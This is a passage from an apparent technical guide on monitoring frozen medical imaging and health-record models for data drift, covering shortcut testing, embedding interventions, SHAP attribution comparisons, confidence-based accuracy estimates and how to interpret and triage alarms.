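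Later studies found demographic information in many other models. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that disease models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images all encoded age, race and sex, and linked this to unequal performance between groups. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that the embeddings of a large general-purpose encoder differed more by sex and race than those of a network trained on CheXpert. A hospital that switches to such an encoder may therefore find more demographic information in its embeddings, even if the new head doesn't use it.

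### Shortcut testing

To find out whether encoded information affects the predictions, researchers can vary how much of it the network encodes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for age in networks that detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays:

1. Add a second head that predicts the patient's age, and train both heads together with the encoder.
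2. Multiply the training signal from the age head by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the encoder represent age more strongly, and a negative one makes it remove information about age.
3. Repeat with 25 factors and five random starts for each, which gives 125 networks.
4. For each network, train a probe to predict age from the frozen embedding, and measure how much the network's errors vary with age.
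5. Calculate the correlation between the two measures across the networks.

In step 4, the researchers fitted separate logistic regressions of the model's positive results on age for patients with and without the disease. They measure unfairness as the average size of the two slopes, which is zero if neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate changes with age. If networks that encode age more strongly are also more unfair, they conclude that the training setup produces a shortcut. They don't count the use of age as a shortcut if it improves performance considerably, because age can be a real risk factor.

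They tested the method on the original data and on two altered versions, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion and one with almost none. They also tested a skin-disease model's predictions of acne. The probe's error is larger when the network encodes less information about age, so a negative correlation indicates a shortcut:

| Data | Difference in average age | Correlation | p-value |
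|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | close to zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The amount of age information in the embedding was a poor guide to how much that information affected the predictions. Among networks whose probes predicted age with an average error of about nine years, those trained on balanced data were almost perfectly fair, but for those trained on biased data, the odds of a positive result among patients with the same true status changed by about 47% per decade of age. Training on biased data also gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.901) than training on the original data (0.882), so monitoring the AUROC would not have revealed the shortcut.

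When the task was detecting an enlarged heart, networks that encoded race more strongly were also less fair. The correlation between unfairness and the AUROC for predicting race was 0.47, where a higher AUROC means stronger encoding. Some networks were fairer than the original network and just as accurate.

Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't explain the acne model's lower sensitivity in older patients, but the acne result is better described as inconclusive. The correlation for acne is so close to the one for the original effusion data that chance could easily account for the difference.

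Shortcut testing requires the training data and more than a hundred training runs, so it is a test for developers, not hospitals. It evaluates a training method rather than a particular trained model. A hospital can ask a vendor for the results, but it still has to test the frozen model it uses.

### Removing an attribute and retraining the classifier

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared how embeddings encoded 24 patient characteristics with how classifiers used them, in 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They trained logistic regressions on embeddings from six frozen encoders to detect ten findings. For each characteristic, they then subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, retrained the logistic regressions and measured how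 far the AUROC fell.

| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe for it | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to recognise than sex but mattered far more, because it often causes findings such as an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the hospital's data explained about half of the variation in the falls. The characteristics ranked in almost the same order for all six encoders. A hospital could use the associations in its own data to decide which characteristics to test first.

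Removing race did little to make accuracy more equal. The gap between the highest and lowest AUROC among racial groups averaged 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in how common the findings are and how they look, and partly to random variation in the smaller groups.

In these results, a near-zero fall in performance means that a classifier can perform about as well without information about sex or race. The original classifier may still have used that information. Because the researchers retrained the classifiers after removing each characteristic, a classifier that had used sex could give more weight to other features instead. To find out whether a deployed model uses a characteristic, staff have to keep the head fixed.

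The removal was also incomplete, as a small non-linear network could still predict sex from the altered embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. A linear head can't use these non-linear traces, but a more complex one might. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical embeddings, also notes that directions related to bias can persist after this kind of removal.

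### Changing one feature in a frozen model

Staff keep the model's weights fixed, change one feature in the embedding or the input, and run the rest of the model. They record how far each patient's prediction moves and, if outcomes are available, how accuracy changes in each patient group. Repeating this in both windows shows whether the predictions now depend more on that feature.

The average change in predicted risk can be misleading by itself. If an edit raises the predicted risk by 5 percentage points in women and lowers it by 5 points in men, the average change may be zero. It is better to report the average absolute change, the number of patients who cross the decision threshold, and separate results for each group.

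**Erasing a direction.** Let u be a direction of length 1 that represents the suspected feature, and m the average of u·z in the reference window. The analyst replaces each embedding z with

z′ = z − (u·z − m)u

Erasing a direction u gives every patient the same value, m, in that direction. For a linear head, the score changes by −(w·u)(u·z − m), so erasing a direction at right angles to w has no effect. In the two-feature example, erasing the scanner mark raises the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.87 in the reference period but lowers it from 0.84 to 0.61 in the later one. The test therefore detects a change that the distribution of scores doesn't show.

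Erasing the direction given by a probe's weights can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first feature is a scanner signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise without the signal. The best probe subtracts the second feature from the first, which leaves only the signal. If the head uses only the second feature, its score doesn't depend on the scanner. But erasing the probe's direction adds half of the scanner signal to the second feature, so now the score does. Erasing the direction of the difference between the two scanners' average embeddings avoids this problem.

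That difference, like a probe for portable machines, can partly reflect illness, so it is best calculated among patients with the same diagnosis. Otherwise, erasing it can lower accuracy even if the head's output doesn't depend on the scanner itself.

**Masking a feature.** The analyst sets one named feature to zero or to its usual value. EXPOSE did this with sparse features related to the scanner. With health records, the analyst can also mask an input, such as a blood test result. Masking can underestimate how much the model relies on a feature if other features contain the same information. For example, blood creatinine and urea both rise in kidney failure, so masking one may hardly change the prediction even if the model uses both.

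Masking one test can also produce an unrealistic record. A record with normal creatinine and extremely high urea, for example, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it is weak evidence of how the model handles real patients. Deleting the result instead may not help, because some models treat a missing test as a sign of low risk. It is safer to mask both tests together, or to replace them with the results of a similar patient from the reference window.

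Also masking randomly chosen features shows how much of the effect comes from masking itself. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) used this control with a model that detects card fraud. Replacing the feature ranked most important with its median changed the model's score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one. For 20 features, the ratio was 12.2.

**Editing the image.** An analyst might cover the letter that marks the left or right side of an X-ray to see whether the prediction changes. If the cover is a black rectangle, the prediction may change because of its unusual, sharp edges. Filling the area with nearby background and making an equally large edit elsewhere in the image help to separate the effect of the letter from the effect of editing. The analyst can also add the letter to images that lack it. If adding the letter raises the score and removing it lowers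 the score, the model is more likely to be relying on the letter than reacting to the edits.

If a feature is spread across the image, an edit that doesn't change the prediction is weak evidence that the model ignores that feature. Gichoya and colleagues divided X-rays into nine parts and found that removing any one of them hardly affected the prediction of race. In most cases, a single part was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Covering one area therefore can't rule out that the model relies on a feature present everywhere, such as the texture of a scanner's noise.

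**Swapping the scanner style.** To test the effect of a scanner, the analyst makes images from scanner A look as if they came from scanner B, while keeping the anatomy the same. A simple version matches the average brightness m and the contrast s:

new value = m_B + (old value − m_A) × s_B / s_A

If scanner A has an average of 100 and a contrast of 20, and scanner B has 120 and 30, a pixel with a value of 110 on scanner A becomes 135 when adjusted to match scanner B. This adjustment doesn't reproduce differences in noise or sharpness. It can also transfer signs of disease, because fluid in the lungs looks white on an X-ray. If scanner B mostly serves patients with fluid in their lungs, part of its higher average brightness comes from the fluid.

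A generative network can imitate a scanner more closely, but it may add or remove lesions if the proportion of sick patients differs between its two sets of training images. Radiologists should therefore compare a sample of the edited images with the originals. A laboratory can avoid this problem with tissue slides by scanning the same slides on both machines. Repeating X-rays just for this test would expose patients to extra radiation.

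For any of these interventions, the analyst can also measure how far the edited embeddings are from those of the reference cases. If they are much further away than ordinary patients' embeddings, the result shows how the model behaves on inputs it will probably never receive.

### Comparing attributions over time

Each intervention tests a cause that someone already suspects. Attributions can suggest other causes, because they score every input feature for its contribution to a prediction. They don't require outcomes either, so staff can calculate them immediately.

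The most common method is SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a payout among players in game theory. It considers every order in which the model could learn a patient's features, and averages how much the prediction changes when a given feature becomes known. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature i is

wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the feature's average in the comparison data. A patient's contributions always add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction.

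Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tracked SHAP values in a model that predicts which patients in Southampton's emergency department will be admitted to hospital. The model consists of decision trees and uses information available at triage, such as age, vital signs and main complaint. They trained it on 40,309 attendances from 2019 and tested it on later ones, including 4,726 after the UK's first lockdown began on 23 March 2020. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 after it began.

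Each week, they calculated every feature's average share of the total contribution, ignoring signs. In March 2020, breathing rate and mode of arrival became more important and the recorded complaint became less so. The AUROC did not fall significantly in the first weeks of the pandemic, so the attributions changed before a loss of accuracy was detectable. Accuracy may already have been falling undetected, since weekly AUROCs are imprecise.

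The changes had different causes. Staff recorded vital signs for more patients, and fewer people with minor injuries walked in. The hospital's system had no complaint category for COVID-19 at first, so staff often chose a vague one such as "unwell adult". The importance of breathing rate had also peaked in December 2019, possibly because of flu, so a change in attributions doesn't necessarily require action.

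A feature's share can also change when its contribution does not. If two features each contribute 1 and the first rises to 2, the second feature's share falls from 50% to 33%. Staff should therefore keep the original signed values alongside the shares.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) turn the comparison into a formal test in *Explanation Shift*. They calculate SHAP values for old and new cases, then train a domain classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. They call a difference between the sets an explanation shift, and the classifier's weights show which features contribute to the shift.

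One of their examples closely resembles the two-feature example. A model adds two features, the first evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but the first feature's contribution has moved from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second feature's contribution has fallen by the same amount. (The paper describes the predictions as evenly distributed between 0 and 3. They actually lie between 1 and 3 and cluster around 2, but they are the same in both periods, so the argument still holds.)

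In another example, a feature that the model doesn't use shifts by one standard deviation. A test on the inputs detects the shift, but the attributions don't change. Monitoring attributions could therefore reduce alarms about irrelevant features.

Comparing contributions helps less for a linear head on an embedding, because each contribution is the embedding feature times a fixed weight, minus a constant. Unless some of the head's weights are exactly zero, a linear domain classifier without a penalty on large weights reaches the same AUROC on the contributions as on the embedding. But distances such as the Wasserstein distance are more informative on the contributions, because features with larger weights count for more.

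Mougan and colleagues tested their method on tabular data and left open whether it is useful for images. Contributions of single pixels would be hard to compare between patients, because their organs are never in exactly the same place. Contributions of named embedding features are more practical. The method can't detect concept drift, because it doesn't use outcomes.

### Objections to SHAP

Many critics object to how SHAP treats correlated features. Suppose a model uses only creatinine, and urea is perfectly correlated with it. One version of SHAP estimates unknown features from the known ones, so it gives each test half of the credit. Another version fills in unknown features independently and correctly gives urea no credit, but it evaluates the model on impossible combinations of results. The second version is better for monitoring which features a model relies on, and analysts can reduce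 the problem of impossible combinations by treating strongly correlated tests as one feature. They should also use the same version and the same comparison data in every window, because changing either can change the attributions even when the model stays the same.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, raise the different objection that SHAP values can look stable while a model becomes more harmful. In one experiment they distorted people's age and race in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. The false positive rate rose from 37.84% to 70.39% in the group they treated as protected and from 10.17% to 36.17% in the other group, but the top of the SHAP ranking stayed largely the same.

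However, the ranking is a very coarse summary because it uses the average size of each feature's contributions and discards their signs. It stays the same if the averages for three features rise from 3, 2 and 1 to 4, 3 and 2. The model and its threshold stayed fixed in this experiment, so false positives could increase only if more people who did not reoffend received high scores. Since contributions add up to the score, some of them must have changed too. Comparing the signed values separately for each group would be a fairer test of SHAP than comparing rankings.

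Zafar and colleagues recommend combining SHAP with other checks, including a simple decision tree that imitates the model and a domain classifier. The combined system raised an alarm in every experiment, even when the AUROC hardly changed. But every experiment included a shift, so the results don't show how often the system would raise a false alarm. This is a serious gap because a tree fitted to new data can change its top features by chance.

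Ozechi's fraud study examines whether explanations remain accurate as data change. It used ExIFFI, a method designed for isolation forests, rather than SHAP. Ozechi replaced each transaction's five most important features with their medians and measured the relative change in the score. For a frozen model, this change fell by 9.1% over four consecutive periods, from 0.0349 to 0.0317, while the ranking of features stayed fairly similar. Ozechi interprets this as the explanations becoming less accurate, but the features' values may instead have moved closer to the medians, so that replacing them had less effect.

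When Ozechi tested the old model's explanations on retrained models, the features they identified had only 72% to 77% as much effect as those identified by the retrained models' own explanations. After an update, staff should therefore recalculate attributions for the reference cases instead of comparing new attributions with those stored from the old version.

A reply to all these objections is that attributions only need to suggest what to test. If breathing rate seems to have become more important, staff can check this by replacing it with realistic reference values in both windows and measuring the effect on predictions and accuracy.

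### Evidence from models in clinical use

None of these studies followed a clinical model in routine use and showed that it had come to depend on different features while its accuracy stayed the same. Southampton's admission model, whose attributions changed in early March 2020, comes closest. But the researchers tested it only on past records and did not confirm the changes by intervening on the features, and its AUROC later fell. The chest X-ray studies by Glocker, Brown, Kim and their colleagues intervened or compared different networks, but did not follow a model over time.

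Even simpler evidence is scarce for triage models. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely examined how these models' inputs change over time or how those changes affect performance.

A convincing study would apply the same intervention to a frozen model in two periods and show that the intervention's effect on accuracy had changed. It would also need enough patients to show that overall accuracy had stayed the same. For an AUROC near 0.84, estimating the difference between two periods to within 0.02 takes about 1,500 sick and 1,500 well patients in each period.

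## Reading the result beside accuracy and calibration

Embeddings and performance can each change without the other, so staff need to read the two results together. Performance includes calibration as well as the AUROC, because a shift in prevalence can spoil calibration without affecting the AUROC. A quick way to check calibration is to compare the sum of the predicted risks with the number of patients who had the outcome. If the risks of 1,000 patients add up to 100 but 160 of them have the outcome, the predicted risks are too low, since chance would rarely move the count more than about 19 from 100.

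| Embeddings | Performance | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No important change, or too few patients to detect one | Check the number of patients and carry on |
| Shifted | Steady | A change that the head ignores, or gains and losses that cancel out | Check patient groups separately and test reliance on what changed |
| Shifted | Changed | Harder or easier cases, a new prevalence, or a fault in a scanner or in the software before the model | Find what changed and rule out a fault first |
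| Steady | Changed | Concept drift, a change in how staff record outcomes, or a shift too small to detect | Check the recorded outcomes, then look for changes in treatment or disease |

The representation comparison has to cover the same patients as the accuracy and calibration results. If outcomes take 90 days to arrive, the latest AUROC is computed from patients seen three months ago, so staff should read it beside the embeddings from that month.

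### Chest X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, by Kore and colleagues, describes a case where the data shifted but performance held steady. The study covers 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The model detected 14 findings, and its average AUROC stayed nearly flat when COVID-19 arrived. An MMD test on an autoencoder's features and the model's outputs detected the shift in the data, but with a delay.

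Part of the delay may come from the sample size. Each comparison used 500 images from a recent period and 500 from an earlier one. In a separate simulation, Kore and colleagues replaced a growing share of the images with images of men. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even with half of them replaced. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 only once they had replaced 40%. Other changes were easier to detect. For example, replacing 5% of 4,000 images with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to bring the p-value below 0.05.

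The flat AUROC is also less reassuring than it seems. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the average did not measure whether the model recognised it. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the software's accuracy may have changed too. Averaging over findings also hides changes. When the researchers added more patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for single diseases changed more. Single-disease scores are also noisier, so a hospital that tracks all 14 should expect more false alarms.

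Because the test used an autoencoder's features and the model's outputs, it shows changed patients or images, not changed reasons.

### Similar shifts with opposite effects

The size of a representation shift is a poor indicator of how much a model's performance has declined. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, by Guan and Zhou, the MMD was about 25 times the baseline at both new hospitals, yet the frozen model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other.

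The model's design helps explain how this can happen. It compares the image embedding z with two text embeddings, one for "tumour" and one for "normal", all scaled to length 1. The predicted probability of a tumour depends only on

score = α z·(t_tumour − t_normal)

where α is a fixed number. This is a linear head, so MMD can register a large shift in the 512 features of z that changes no prediction. Even movement along the head's direction leaves the AUROC unchanged if it is the same for every image. The AUROC falls when tumour and normal images move closer together along that direction, or spread out so that they overlap more.

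The predictions fit this explanation. At the hospital where the AUROC fell, the probabilities for tumour and normal images overlapped heavily and lay closer to 0.5, while at the other hospital they remained well separated.

### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

Guan and Zhou turn this observation into an indicator that needs no diagnoses. For predicted probabilities pᵢ, it is the average of

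2 × |pᵢ − 0.5|

A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.6, and a prediction of 0.47 scores 0.06. A second version subtracts the average entropy from 1. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for a probability of 0 or 1, so this score also falls when predictions become less certain.

The first version fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the AUROC dropped, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. The result covers 40 batches of images, 20 from each hospital, so it amounts to two comparisons rather than 40. Every batch was half tumour and half normal, which removed the effect of prevalence.

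*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi, 2021) gives broader support for the idea. Across several kinds of shift in non-medical images, neither MMD nor the Fréchet distance estimated accuracy reliably, but the drop in average confidence did much better. For a yes-or-no prediction, confidence is the larger of the predicted probability p and 1 − p. If the model is calibrated, average confidence equals accuracy.

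Most networks are overconfident, so their average confidence has to be corrected first. The usual method is to divide the scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities, with T chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on labelled cases. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that using one T for all diagnoses works badly when a disease is rare. Networks tend to be too confident about the common class and not confident enough about the rare one, so a single T can make average confidence match overall accuracy while worsening the confidence errors for each class.

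Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each class, which also lets them estimate sensitivity. If the corrected risks of all patients add up to 100, and those of the flagged patients add up to 70, the estimated sensitivity is 70%. Their method reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods in real-world classification tasks. They mainly studied changes in how images were acquired, which largely preserve the relation between image and disease.

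Confidence can be misleading in at least two situations.

Suppose a model gives every sick patient a risk of 0.7 and every well patient 0.05. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, Guan and Zhou's indicator falls from 0.85 to 0.75. This drop is larger than the one at the failing hospital, although the model still ranks every sick patient above every well one.

A model can stay confident while its accuracy falls. In the later period of the moving-mean example, suppose the predicted risks are calibrated and staff use a 50% threshold. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 76%. If the scanner mark stops tracking disease and averages 0.8 in both groups, accuracy drops to 56%, but average confidence drops only to 73%. Anyone using confidence to estimate accuracy would therefore expect a loss of 3 percentage points instead of 20. The indicator falls by about 0.07, which would be a useful warning.

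*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the same circularity in fraud detection. Estimates based on confidence depend on calibration, which concept drift damages, so they tend to be too high when accurate estimates matter most.

Staff can also reproduce the shift in old cases with known outcomes and measure how the model performs on them. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests this with images altered to represent a different scanner or patient group. For combinations of changes in chest X-rays, the gain or loss in performance on altered images correlated strongly with that on real ones (r = 0.95). Performance moved in the same direction on altered and real images in every test of a scanner change and in 83% of tests of a demographic change. But a stress test covers only the changes that staff have identified and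 can imitate.

They also need to know what caused the change. A fall in the number of recorded lactate results could mean that doctors are ordering fewer tests or that a faulty interface is losing some of the results. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces population changes and data faults separately on labelled data to estimate how much performance a repair would restore. In its experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved the estimates.

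### Overall figures and patient groups

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, show how much the answer can depend on how performance is measured. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from diabetes screening and trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease. They then simulated shifts by restricting the new images to one group, and trained domain classifiers to detect the change.

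The table gives the network's performance in each group and the number of training images per window that the domain classifier needed. Each test used another 500 images per window.

| New images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Training images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients (no shift) | 66% | 98% | – |
| White patients only | 54% | 99% | 100 |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 82% | 96% | 500 |
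| Lowest acceptable image quality only | 66% | 97% | 500 |
| Latin American patients only | 66% | 98% | 2,000 |
| Women only | 66% | 98% | 30,000, with 79% of shifts detected |

The shifts to women and to Latin American patients were the hardest to detect, and they had almost no effect on performance. But easy detection did not necessarily mean that a shift was harmful. The domain classifier readily detected the shift in image quality, although that shift left sensitivity unchanged and lowered specificity by one percentage point.

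The shift to White patients mattered because the network missed 46% of those who needed a referral instead of 34%. Yet its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 95% compared with 94%. Most people in screening have no serious eye disease, so a small gain in specificity raised accuracy more than a large loss of sensitivity lowered it. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have recorded an improvement. For patients with other conditions, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, so whether performance improved depends on how the clinic weighs missed disease against unnecessary referrals.

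Sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. The lowest figure, for Native American patients, has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points because it comes from 261 images, of which about 37 would show disease if the overall rate applied. The gap between White patients (54%) and Indian patients (79%) is based on many more images and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Koch and colleagues trained the domain classifiers on the images, so their detection results, like those from the Ontario X-rays, concern changes in patients and images rather than in how the network reaches its predictions. They also caution that their network was not fit for clinical use, partly because its sensitivity was low.

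Health records show similar differences between groups. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) predicted death within two weeks for 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When they moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 in patients aged 65 or older but rose by 0.07 in younger ones. A precision-based score fell by 0.26 in the younger group, even though the AUROC rose.

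At one hospital, the number of tests for BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, changed. The AUROC then fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. An upgrade of the troponin test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift. Subasri and colleagues calculated the spreads for these figures from five training runs, so the spreads don't include the uncertainty from having few patients in a group.

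### A change that leaves no trace in the embeddings

Comparing embeddings cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the distribution of inputs stays the same. A frozen model computes the embedding from the input alone, so the distributions of embeddings, scores and attributions also stay the same. A test comparing them therefore raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate, however many patients it includes.

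*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine, and would greatly overestimate the risk after vaccination. Suppose the model does not receive vaccination status and its input data look the same as before, but hospital patients die half as often. The embeddings would not change. If the risk had halved for everyone, the patients' order of risk would also stay the same, so the AUROC might hardly change either, and only a calibration check would clearly show the problem.

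Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) created this kind of change on purpose in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They fitted a simulator to a mental health survey of technology workers. A classifier made of decision trees predicted whether a person had sought treatment, mainly from how much their condition interfered with their work. The researchers weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, by up to half, without changing the distribution of the 22 inputs.

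The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, and its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.74. None of the monitors gave a reliable warning. One, which reconstructed the inputs from five components, never raised an alarm. Another, which tracked the largest change in any single input, exceeded its threshold at 14 of the 21 points measured, starting when the link had weakened by only 5%. These were false alarms, because the simulator never changed the inputs. The study used survey data and no embeddings, but embeddings computed from the same inputs could not have revealed more.

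Solozobov obtained a similar result with about 590,000 card transactions. A combined monitor detected every simulated change in the inputs, but did not detect concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

Outcomes are the only direct evidence of such a change, and they may arrive late. Lafrance and colleagues simulated 300 cases a day and checked whether precision had dropped by more than 0.05. With immediate outcomes, the check first raised an alarm after about 10 days. A one-week delay in the outcomes postponed the alarm by a week. With a one-month delay, the check raised no alarm, but the simulation lasted only about five weeks, so it is unclear whether an alarm would have come later.

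Concept drift in hospitals often affects the inputs as well. COVID-19 weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis in Michigan, and it also brought in different patients. Comparing embeddings can detect the change in patients, but not the change in the link between fever and sepsis.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a hospital checks 50 windows in a year, and performance has fallen in five of them. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful windows and 30% of the harmless ones:

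| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 13.5 | 31.5 | 45 |
| Total | 18 | 32 | 50 |

Only 4.5 of the 18 alarms are right, or 25%. An alarm still raises the probability of harm from 10% to 25%, and no alarm lowers it to 1.6%. If only one window in 50 were harmful, about 6% of alarms would be right. With five harmful windows, at least half of the alarms would be right only if the detector flagged no more than 10% of the harmless windows.

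A test at the 5% level can flag 30% of harmless windows, because the 5% applies only to windows without any shift, and many harmless windows contain a real shift that doesn't affect performance. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues measured how often detectors flag such windows in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026). They tested networks for tabular data on 14 data sets, including heart disease, hospital readmission and pathology images converted to embeddings. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, as it did on seven data sets.

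In batches of 128 cases, an MMD test flagged an average of 94% of the harmful shifts and 83% of the harmless ones. It flagged every batch from five of the seven harmless data sets, including one where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Suppose 15 of the hospital's 45 harmless windows contained a harmless shift and the other 30 contained none. A detector with the same 83% rate on harmless shifts and a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted windows would flag 15 × 0.83 + 30 × 0.05 ≈ 14 of the 45, or about 31%.

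Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of features can track harm perfectly. As long as the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, accuracy changes only when cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but a comparison of features also detects movement elsewhere. Suppose a model is always right about patient types A and B and always wrong about type C. Accuracy stays the same if 30% of patients change from A to B, but falls by five points if only 5% change from A to C.

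Their own detector, CALD, comes somewhat closer to measuring harm. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions for the new cases while still predicting the labelled old ones correctly. Doing both is easier when the new cases differ from the old ones, so CALD raises an alarm when the error on the old cases is unusually low.

With the better of the two networks, CALD flagged 95% of the harmful shifts and 43% of the harmless ones. In the hospital example, about 38% of its alarms would be right, compared with 25% for MMD. The researchers tuned CALD for each data set using known shifted cases, which a hospital would not have. However, a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

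False alarms take time to check, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* warns that they can also lead a hospital to switch a system off. There is little evidence on how often alarms are right in routine use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, in medicine and elsewhere. Only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 included no formal evaluation. A hospital should therefore record what each alarm turned out to mean and work out how often its own alarms are right.

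### Using alarms to direct a small labelling budget

An alarm that is right 25% of the time is poor grounds for withdrawing a model, but it can show where to spend doctors' time. Suppose the hospital can pay for 1,800 expert diagnoses a year. The model is normally wrong in 10% of cases, and in 20% during a harmful window. The hospital can label 36 cases in each of the 50 windows, or 100 in each of the 18 flagged ones:

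| | 36 cases in every window | 100 cases in each flagged window |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed to declare harm | 7 | 16 |
| Chance of recognising a harmful window that staff check | 60% | 87% |
| Harmful windows found, out of 5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmless windows declared harmful | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Labelling only the flagged windows finds more of the harmful windows and produces fewer false findings. But it would almost never find concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because windows with such drift trigger no more alarms than harmless windows without a shift. The hospital should keep part of the labelling budget, perhaps a third, for random cases from every month. It can pool these cases over several months to detect a lasting change.

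The labeled cases also have to represent the current patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. The model gives false alerts for 7 of the 90 men and 2 of the 10 women, or 9% overall. If 90% of patients are now women and the hospital still labels 90 men and 10 women, it still measures 9%, but the true rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 7.8% = 18.8%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23% for these rates, which don't follow from its counts.) Staff can use a shift in the embeddings as a sign that the sample needs updating, even when the measured performance is steady.

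Staff can learn more from each label by combining it with the error estimate based on the model's confidence. Suppose that estimate is 27% across 2,000 new patients. Doctors diagnose a random 100 of them and find that the model was wrong about 42, while the estimate for those 100 was 25%. The estimate was 17 percentage points too low in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 patients is 27% + 17% = 44%. This correction is more precise when confidence better predicts which patients the model gets wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this kind of estimate to raise an alarm when the error exceeds its normal level, while limiting the probability of a false alarm.

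A purely random sample may include too few patients from small groups. If the shift mainly affects one ward or age group, staff can label extra cases there and weight each group by its share of all patients when they calculate the overall figure. Sensitivity needs care because it depends only on sick patients. With 40 sick patients in a group and a sensitivity of 70%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so staff could easily miss a loss as large as the one among White patients in the retinal study. With 160 sick patients, the margin is about 7 points.

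## Deciding what to do after an alarm

When an alarm goes off, staff don't know whether the cause is a software fault, a new mix of patients or a model that has begun to miss disease. They need a set order for checking these causes and a rule, agreed in advance, for how to handle patients in the meantime. If a radiologist reads every scan, the model can usually stay on during the checks. If the model clears scans by itself, radiologists should read those scans until staff know more.

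### The order of checks

1. Rerun the stored benchmark exams, and look for missing fields, changed units and unfamiliar codes in the new records.
2. Compare like with like, to find which scanner, ward or group of patients accounts for the shift.
3. Ask doctors to diagnose a random sample of the new cases, plus extra cases from the group that changed.
4. Compare sensitivity, specificity and calibration with their reference values, overall and in each group.
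5. Test whether the predictions now depend more on whatever has changed.
6. Choose a response and set a date to check that it worked.

Checking for data faults comes first because they can affect every patient and are often quick to find. Labelling cases before a fault is repaired also wastes effort, since staff have to measure performance again afterwards. To confirm that a fault explains the whole shift, staff can repair the data, recompute the embeddings and check whether the distance drops back below the threshold.

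| Result of the checks | Response | Who can usually carry it out |
|---|---|---|
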